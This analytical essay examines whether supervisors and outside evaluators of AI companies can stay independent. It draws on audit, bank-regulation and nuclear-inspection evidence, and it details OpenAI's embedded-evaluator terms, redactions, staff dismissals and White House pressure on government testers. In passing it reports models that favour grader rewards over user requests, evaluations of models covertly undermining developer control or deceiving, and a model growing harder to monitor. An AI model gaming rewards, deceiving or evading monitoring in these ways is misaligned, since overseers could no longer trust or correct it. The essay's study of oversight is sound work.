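The strongest experimental evidence concerns auditors hired by the companies they audit. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found this system largely corrupt. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were usually higher.

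For two years the researchers changed the audit rules for a randomly selected group of plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. According to 3ie (2019), the auditors' reports improved and the plants polluted less.

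The plants subject to the new rules were chosen at random, so differences between plants cannot easily explain the result. But the researchers introduced central payment, random assignment of auditors and rechecking together, so their separate effects are unknown. Without rechecks, an auditor with no financial tie to a plant might still have copied last year's figures.

Someone could also recheck a reading by returning to the chimney and measuring again. Some evidence about AI models can be rechecked this way, for example when a second team can repeat a test, but no one can repeat a measurement to check whether managers were reckless when they approved a training run.

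The factory audits suggest that who pays matters even where outright corruption is less common. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 rather than 6.5) when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. This effect was twice that of the auditor having audited the factory before. The brand usually decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that the decision depended on a factory's record, but this was not an experiment. For AI, these results are most relevant to proposals in which a company would hire its own outside auditor. They provide little evidence about salaried government staff, whom the company neither chooses nor pays.

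### Would hoping for a job make supervisors softer or tougher?

Economists have two rival theories of the revolving door. In the quid pro quo theory, companies reward lenient supervisors with jobs. In the "regulatory schooling" theory, they hire supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, which gives ambitious supervisors a reason to be strict and to master complicated regulations.

The theories predict that supervisors will leave for industry at different times. If companies hire supervisors to reward leniency, more should leave when enforcement is weak. If companies hire them for their expertise, more should leave when enforcement is intense, because companies then most need someone who understands the regulator.

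In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators to compare movements in and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions across states and over time. More people both left and joined regulation when enforcement was intense. Lucca and colleagues concluded that this pattern fitted the regulatory schooling hypothesis and seemed inconsistent with a quid pro quo.

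This is useful evidence about the overall job market, but it cannot show how any particular person behaved before leaving. A few supervisors could have traded leniency for jobs while many more left for ordinary reasons. People who post a CV online may also differ from those who do not. And a crisis can increase both enforcement and demand for compliance staff, even if companies don't care whether the people they hire had been strict.

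Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened after financial firms hired former regulators. Their sample covered 994 publicly traded firms, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and the firm did more to manage risk. The change was greatest when the new executive came from an agency that directly monitors firms' financial risk, and it did not appear at unregulated firms.

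This favours the schooling theory, since a firm that hired someone as a reward would have no obvious reason to become more careful. But the firm may have already decided to reduce its risks and hired a former regulator to help. The study also covers senior executives, who may have left government years earlier, so it provides little evidence about a junior examiner hoping for a first job in industry.

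A firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced one of these appointments, according to the *Review of Finance*'s summary of *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017). The new executives also earned a salary premium. Either theory can explain these results, because investors and employers would value both an executive who manages risk well and one who can persuade former colleagues to be lenient.

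*Inconsistent Regulators* found that job prospects did not explain the leniency of state supervisors, which also counts against a general quid pro quo. Overall, the evidence suggests that hope of a job does not usually make bank supervisors lenient, but it does not show that Michael Silva or any other individual was unaffected. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reasonably argues that the revolving door is not a single practice and that its effects depend on the circumstances.

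The incentives that the schooling theory describes also have drawbacks. Supervisors who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules. They may also concentrate on technical violations that demonstrate their expertise, even when a simpler question matters more to the public. At an AI company, a supervisor could impress a future employer much more by finding a subtle flaw in a test than by asking whether the company should train the model at all.

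Agencies also lose experience when regulators leave. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of regulators who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Cochrane (2014) reports that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulators and industry each year. A supervisor who stays at an AI company for only two years may never become too familiar with it, but may also leave just as they begin to understand its systems.

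### Residence and rare dangers

No study isolates how working inside a company affects a supervisor's willingness to escalate a rare and severe risk. The factory auditors, restaurant inspectors and FDA investigators were visitors. Hirtle and colleagues measured supervisors' hours without separating time spent inside banks from time spent outside them. Their comparison also excluded the very largest banks, where resident examiners are most common, because those banks had no close match elsewhere. The largest top-ranked company with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, while the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion.

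The outcomes studied are also a poor guide to severe risks. An inspector who reports a dirty kitchen risks little, while a supervisor who challenges an AI company's most important release could lose a great deal of goodwill. Familiarity could have a small effect on routine reports and a very large one on that decision, or the danger could be so serious that the supervisor disregards friendship altogether. Bank failures would be a closer comparison, but Hirtle and colleagues found them too rare to analyse.

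Researchers would struggle to fill this gap by watching AI companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resident supervisors escalate 40% of grave concerns and supervisors who work elsewhere escalate 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 40 grave concerns in each group, or 80 in total. If five companies each produced one a year, this would take 16 years. The researchers would also have to find the concerns that supervisors never raised.

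## How independent are the outsiders who examine AI companies today?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about as much access as an employee. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on much narrower terms. OpenAI decides what these evaluators can see and can ask them to cut evidence from their reports, and people in this small field often move between the evaluators and the companies. Money is probably a smaller threat to the evaluators' independence, since at least two of the four organisations take none from OpenAI.

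### Who examines the companies

Small research organisations do much of the public work of examining AI companies. METR and Transluce are non-profits that study how AI systems behave. Apollo Research specialises in whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. No law obliges OpenAI to give any of them access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners.

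The British and US governments have their own testers. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five AI companies would need 75 to 100 supervisors. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on them, it would have between $100,000 and $133,000 for each, including equipment and overheads, and nothing left for its other work.

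Commercial firms, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, also evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations focus on performance and omit important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Firms like this have fewer social ties to AI safety researchers, but they have a commercial reason to keep their clients happy.

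### What OpenAI agreed to

The four organisations have different jobs inside OpenAI:

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
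| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors can see far more than someone who tests a finished product. Depending on the job, OpenAI gives them source code, training data, records from its monitoring systems, and versions of models saved at different stages of training. Transluce can also read the reasoning that models write before they answer, and can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

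Even so, none of the four is an embedded supervisor like those in banks. The two stays with published lengths last weeks or months, and each team has a defined task rather than a general duty to watch the company. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

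Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the commitments OpenAI made to the White House in September, but not Altman's public promise. That seems right. The difference matters because an assessor with a narrow task can do it well and still have no reason to examine the decision that causes the next accident.

### Who can hold back a finding?

OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

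The right to describe what a company has redacted is a protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. A company that removes a lot will have to explain why to journalists and legislators. But the redactions may still leave readers with a worrying conclusion and no evidence for it, and the company, which has the evidence, can then say that the evaluators misunderstood.

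Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people responsible for oversight should learn about a problem with an internal model, but the public would not learn about it from the report. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, but it describes no route to a government body.

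Under a third restriction, Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. A formal statement also puts the company on record, which makes a false denial riskier. But hearing informal remarks is one of the main benefits of being inside the company, and OpenAI can refuse to confirm the awkward ones. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI declined.

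Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give the company time to fix problems first. Delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

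### Critical findings that did come out

Evaluators have published findings that companies would probably have preferred to keep private. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack described in detail how OpenAI's agents had behaved, although METR admitted that concern about future access had affected some of its drafting. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models, which NPR reports worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly published evidence that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for.

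These cases are evidence that friendly evaluators publish bad news as well as good. They are weaker evidence that evaluators don't soften their findings, because a concern dropped in exchange for continued access would not appear in any report. METR's admission, which it had no obligation to make, is the best direct evidence of this pressure.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, is the clearest case of an examiner withholding results. It stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has become more lenient or compare its conclusions with METR's or Apollo's.

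### Access that a company can withdraw

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides each request. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company with valuable secrets would want to screen visitors, but it could also use a veto to keep out someone who had been difficult before, and give security as the reason.

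Transluce may face the most pressure at the end of the pilot. It and OpenAI plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The six-week pilot starts in early December and should end in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be finishing its report and negotiating over redactions at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the larger project. In the earlier model of when a supervisor gains from escalating, this timing raises *R*, the loss of cooperation that follows from raising a concern.

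Transluce has reduced the danger by promising to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI would then have some reason not to punish a critical report, since people would notice if the larger project suddenly shrank. This protection depends on public interest in the subject, which was high in late 2026 but may not last.

A group with many partners is also hurt less by losing one. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, set conditions for evaluators to work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. If evaluators all refused to accept less than agreed minimum terms, a company could not simply replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one. But with so few qualified groups, a company could turn to a commercial auditor that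 had never signed on to those terms.

### Who pays

OpenAI is not paying Transluce or its staff for the pilot, although it covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Curi reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. These arrangements remove the incentive to please a paying client, which badly damaged the Gujarat factory audits. Dependence on free computing is a smaller problem, but it still matters because METR could not have read the Hugging Face records in time without it.

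Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. Still, the possibility of a sale could affect a whole organisation as the hope of a job affects one examiner. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat its work as an independent check.

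### The same people on both sides

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, shows how people move around this field. Tomek Korbak worked with Anthropic before OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, where Apollo now has a team. In the other direction, Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

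Three or four careers are too few to show how common such moves are. The bank studies suggest that hoping for a job in industry does not usually make supervisors lenient, but an AI evaluator has far fewer possible employers than a bank examiner. Someone who offends one frontier company loses perhaps a fifth of the field's best-known employers. However, a sharp report could impress a safety team that is hiring.

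Social ties have attracted more criticism than job moves. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. METR replied to critics that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, so the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation at the time. A future investigation of OpenAI would need a different lead or at least a prominent disclosure of the marriage.

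Critics have also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. This is a different complaint from being too close to the companies. An evaluator who shares the movement's worries might exaggerate a danger, while one who shares friends with a company's staff might play it down. One person could do both, for example by being alarmed about AI in general but trusting the safety team at a particular company.

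Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do. This is true, but the same closeness and reliance on insiders led bank regulators to share the banks' assumptions. Shared beliefs do not make a finding wrong, and readers can check METR's published evidence whatever its staff believe, although redactions make this harder. It would help if some evaluators came from outside this community, even if they needed longer to understand the systems.

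### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the company's technical contact for METR. The third, Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published their letter a week later.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the firings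 to METR or the Hugging Face attack, and has not disclosed its specific reasons.

The researchers give a different account for each person:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
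- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

All three deny leaking information to *The Information* for an article about whether OpenAI's Astra model was becoming harder to monitor.

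The two sides may disagree mainly about whether a rule forbade what Korbak did. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, but the letter says the investigation had no precedent and that staff were developing internal policies in real time. If the letter is right, Korbak could have broken a rule as OpenAI now reads it while sincerely believing he was following it. Only the messages and the policies in force at the time could settle this, and outsiders have neither. Neither side says that Wang's dismissal concerned METR, which also makes it harder to accept that OpenAI dismissed all three simply for talking to evaluators.

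The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and announced new assessments about five weeks after the letter. The second fear was closer to what happened because the terms were limited, although OpenAI might have offered the same terms without the dismissal. After the announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

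### Why evaluators need insiders who feel free to talk

The dismissed researchers say that their former colleagues at OpenAI have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey like the one that the Federal Reserve's inspector general carried out among bank supervisors. But the fear would be reasonable even if the dismissals were fully justified, because OpenAI has not said publicly which conduct broke its rules. Its remaining staff have to guess which conversations with evaluators are safe, and they will probably say less than the rules allow.

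Fear of this kind can do a lot of damage because an evaluator usually needs only one person to mention a problem. In an invented example, ten engineers know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the evaluator. The evaluator then hears about it 89% of the time. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 40%. If each engineer's chance stays at 20% but the evaluator can talk to only two of them, it falls to 36%. In practice the effect of fear would be worse, because one frightening event would silence many people at once.

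Apollo's terms include a similar limit. OpenAI approves a list of employees who can speak to the assessors. If any other employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that person, NPR reports. An engineer who is not on the list therefore couldn't raise a worry about a manager without the company's knowledge. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but they have to know whom to ask for. Von Arx told NPR that employees are the ones who "help you find your blind spots".

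The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for a rule letting staff tell outsiders anything, which would be hard to defend because a company has to prevent leaks. A clear statement would burden OpenAI very little, and without one, even a fully independent evaluator might have nothing to report.

### Pressure from the White House

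Government testers do not have to worry about a company cancelling their contract, but they do answer to superiors. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cites an October report in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

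In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April but fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Critics fear the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials could change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said President Trump had set up an AI task force, had asked his science advisers to report on the risks, and would ensure American leadership in the technology.

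Nobody quoted in the story says that an official altered a finding. But an informal reporting line is a poor arrangement even if everyone means well, because it leaves no clear record of who asked for what. Tarullo describes the same problem in bank supervision, where staff learn what their leaders would rather not hear and stop raising it. Political pressure could also make testers harsher. An administration in dispute with one company might welcome a bad result for that company's model and ignore a similar result for a rival's.

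This weakens the current case for relying only on government supervisors in the US. A CAISI examiner inside OpenAI might not care about the company's goodwill but still hesitate to write a report that would embarrass the White House.

### Auditors by 31 December

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors before the end of the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September that contained four commitments and no dates. The dates followed in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

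| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its progress | 31 January 2027 |

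The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to audit against. Because the standards are internal, a company could set itself an easy target and then pass an honest audit.

The deadline still gives Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX a reason to let outsiders in, because a company that misses it will have broken a public promise to the president. But less than a month is very little time to find an auditor with the right skills and negotiate terms, and a company in a hurry may well choose the one that asks for the least access. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

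### Should companies choose their own auditors?

Some people want private organisations to check AI companies permanently. The state would choose the safety outcomes and license several independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets".

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and that political pressures would distort its work. Under its plan, developers could choose to accept oversight from a private body that the government had authorised, and in return they would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Several bodies would try different methods, so one mistaken theory of safety would not govern the whole industry. Oversight would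 cover the company and its practices as well as its individual models, so the private body could examine internal use and training decisions. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that later turned his proposal into model legislation.

CAISSI's troubles make Ball's argument about politics look stronger than it did in 2025. The weak point is the relationship between the verifier and the developer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that under the current plans developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with high standards could then lose clients to one with lower standards, and because there are only about five frontier developers, losing even one would seriously hurt its business.

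Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a lax verifier's authorisation. But officials would first have to discover that it was lax, which takes much of the expertise that the plan assumes they lack. Protection from lawsuits also makes a certificate more valuable, and in Kofman and Lawarree's model of auditing, higher stakes make collusion more expensive to prevent. The factory studies suggest that who pays can have anywhere from a small to a very large effect.

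Legislators have begun to take up the idea of outside verification anyway. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. California's SB 813, which offered a stronger liability shield, failed.

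The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to look closely and charge risky companies more. This should work fairly well for harms common enough to price, but much less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has and has no past disasters from which to estimate the odds.

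The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits, so that companies would not choose their own. This resembles the rules that made audits more accurate in the Gujarat experiment. But companies would join the fee scheme voluntarily, so one that expected a tough auditor might stay out. Assigning auditors would also do little about shared friends and beliefs while most qualified auditors come from the same few organisations.

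## Which safeguards protect a supervisor's judgment, and what do they cost?

Most safeguards work against one kind of pressure and do little about the others. Moving supervisors to a different company every few years may keep them from growing too friendly with one group of engineers, but it won't make a cautious boss pass on their reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried many of these safeguards on its resident inspectors, who have worked inside nuclear power plants since 1978. Its experience suggests that the best-known safeguard, a limit on how long an inspector stays at one plant, is expensive and probably not the most useful.

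### How long should an inspector stay?

Congress worried early on that inspectors who saw the same plant staff every day would lose their objectivity. In response, the NRC chose experienced people as resident inspectors, tightened its code of conduct, kept residents in frequent contact with supervisors elsewhere, planned for at least two residents at every operating plant, and limited each stay to three years. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) traces how that limit changed over the next two decades. The NRC (1998) then raised the limit to seven years, and the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest increase.

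| Date | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would lose experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

Each time the NRC lengthened the limit, its reason was money or recruitment, not evidence that longer stays were harmless. Callan credits the five-year limit with helping to keep inspectors objective, but gives no measurements. In 2025 the agency's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The commissioners asked for a later assessment of the ten-year limit, but only of its effect on recruiting and keeping inspectors.

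Rotation is a heavy burden for nuclear inspectors because they live near the plants and have to move when they change sites. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, voted for the ten-year limit partly because the old one forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. Rotation would be easier for AI supervisors, who could often change companies without moving because several frontier companies have their main offices in or near San Francisco. But they might also keep the same friends, so rotation would do less to separate them from the industry's social life.

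The limit also mattered less in practice than it appears to. In November 1997, when inspectors could stay for up to five years, the average resident had been at the current plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. About 22% of residents had left the programme in the previous year. GAO had found in 1983 that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. The NRC's more pressing problem was therefore that inspectors left too soon.

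### What rotation would cost at AI companies

As a rough illustration of the drawback, suppose five AI companies have six supervisors each, and a new supervisor takes nine months to learn a company. The supervisor then works with full knowledge for the rest of the tour.

| Length of tour | Share of time at full knowledge | Moves a year among 30 supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62.5% | 15 |
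| 3 years | 75% | 10 |
| 5 years | 85% | 6 |
| 10 years | 92.5% | 3 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that supervisors need nine months to learn a company. If they need eighteen months, the middle of GAO's range for nuclear plants, they would have full knowledge for only 50% of a three-year tour and 70% of a five-year tour. Staggering the moves would help. With three-year tours, each six-person team would replace two members a year, and the other four could teach the newcomers. Newcomers could also overlap with the people they replace. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a target of about three months for this handover at plants that handle nuclear fuel. Ten such handovers a year would take up the time of two and a half full-time supervisors.

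Rotation has benefits. Loan officers who expected a successor reported more bad news, and inspectors new to a site usually found somewhat more violations. But in Florida's restaurants, nearly all of the fall in reported violations came the first time an inspector returned, after about six months. If AI supervisors behave similarly, cutting their tours from five years to three would prevent little of the decline, and they would lose a tenth of their time at full knowledge. Frequent moves also weakened trust within the New York Fed's teams. Five years therefore looks like a more sensible limit than two or three, and Wills suggests moving supervisors at least that often.

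Rotating supervisors between AI companies risks spreading trade secrets, a problem that nuclear regulators hardly face. When a nuclear plant asks for help, an inspector may, after consulting managers, refer it to another plant that has solved a similar problem (NRC, 2026). At an AI company, the solution might be a trade secret worth a great deal to a rival. A supervisor who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic will remember which training method failed, even without taking any documents. Companies already face some of this risk when engineers change jobs, but a supervisor may have seen far more than one engineer, and the company cannot refuse to let the supervisor in.

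A gap between postings would reduce the risk of supervisors carrying secrets to a rival company, because secrets in this field go out of date quickly. If each supervisor spent six months training recruits or writing guidance before moving to a rival, ten moves a year would keep an average of five of the thirty supervisors away from the companies. That is a large share to lose when so few people can do the job. The NRC has trouble filling posts that require an ordinary engineering background, and in 2025 its commissioners also opened them to physical scientists.

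### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002 the owner of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel, which holds the radioactive core and its cooling water under high pressure. Acid from leaking water had been eating away the steel for at least four years. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have failed after another two to thirteen months of operation, though it was very unsure of this estimate.

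Its resident inspectors had seen the warning signs. GAO (2004) describes several:

- The rate of unexplained leaks had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. This was well under the limit of 1 gallon, so nobody pursued it hard.
- Staff had cleaned acid deposits from the air coolers 28 times in about two and a half years. Before 1998 the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
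- Rust and acid had clogged the filters on radiation monitors hundreds of times.
- An employee of the plant's owner recalled showing one resident a report in 2000 with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

That inspector did not remember the report but told GAO that the photographs would not have seemed important at the time. The inspector would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The other resident inspector said much the same.

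The inspectors' failure is explained mainly by their not knowing what the deposits might mean, though years of contact may also have made them more willing to trust the company. Some NRC specialists might have known, but the residents and their regional office did not pass on some of what they saw because they thought it minor. From 2000 the agency's rules also kept minor issues out of inspection reports. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force blamed the accident partly on the NRC's failure to put together information it already had. A new inspector would have helped only if that person happened to know about acid corrosion.

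The discovery came from comparing plants. In 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in parts of another plant's reactor lid, the NRC and the industry sorted 69 similar reactors by how long and how hot they had run. The NRC then asked the owners of the most vulnerable ones to plan inspections before the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by December but accepted a mid-February date.

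GAO could not tell whether that compromise was reasonable because the NRC had not clearly recorded its reasons. The agency had at first concluded that the plant did not meet several safety factors, and its own estimate of the risk was higher than it would normally accept. The NRC replied that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient, and that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily it must rely on plants for accurate information. The agency could have insisted on a December shutdown, but officials above the residents chose to compromise, so moving the residents to another plant would not have changed the decision.

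### Comparisons and second opinions

Horizontal reviews, which examine the same issue at several companies, are probably the best protection against a supervisor who has come to see one company's habits as normal. They worked in the 2009 bank stress tests and led, indirectly, to the discovery at Davis-Besse. A regulator could ask all five AI companies who can switch off the monitoring of an unreleased model, how often it happens and who finds out. The main drawback is the work of agreeing on common definitions, since one company may call something an "incident" that another calls an "experiment". Reviewers who compare the companies will also miss any mistake that all five make.

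A regulator can also have the resident team collect and write up the evidence, and have a second team with no daily contact with the company decide how serious it is and whether to issue a finding. This protects judgment because the second team has no friendships at the company to lose, and the residents can honestly tell angry managers that someone else made the decision. But the second team may not understand the company well enough, and it depends on the residents to notice problems and pass them on. The second team should therefore be able to read the residents' original notes, question engineers itself and ask for more tests.

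Visiting specialists do part of this job at nuclear plants, but the NRC plans to use them less. NRC staff have proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The commissioners have told staff to prepare residents to take over some of the specialists' work, and to send a team of engineering inspectors every three years instead of every year. At the same time, residents are gaining the right to stay for ten years. Fewer outside visits would weaken the argument that other safeguards will catch an inspector who has lost objectivity.

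A cheaper safeguard is to send resident inspectors to other sites. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. It also requires managers to watch residents work once a year where practicable, speak to them several times a week, and assess their objectivity in the annual review. In 2025 the agency gave itself a red rating, its worst, on a measure of residents' experience at other sites. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes this to the government shutdown and expects the rating to recover. Even a good rating would not show that inspectors came back from other sites more critical.

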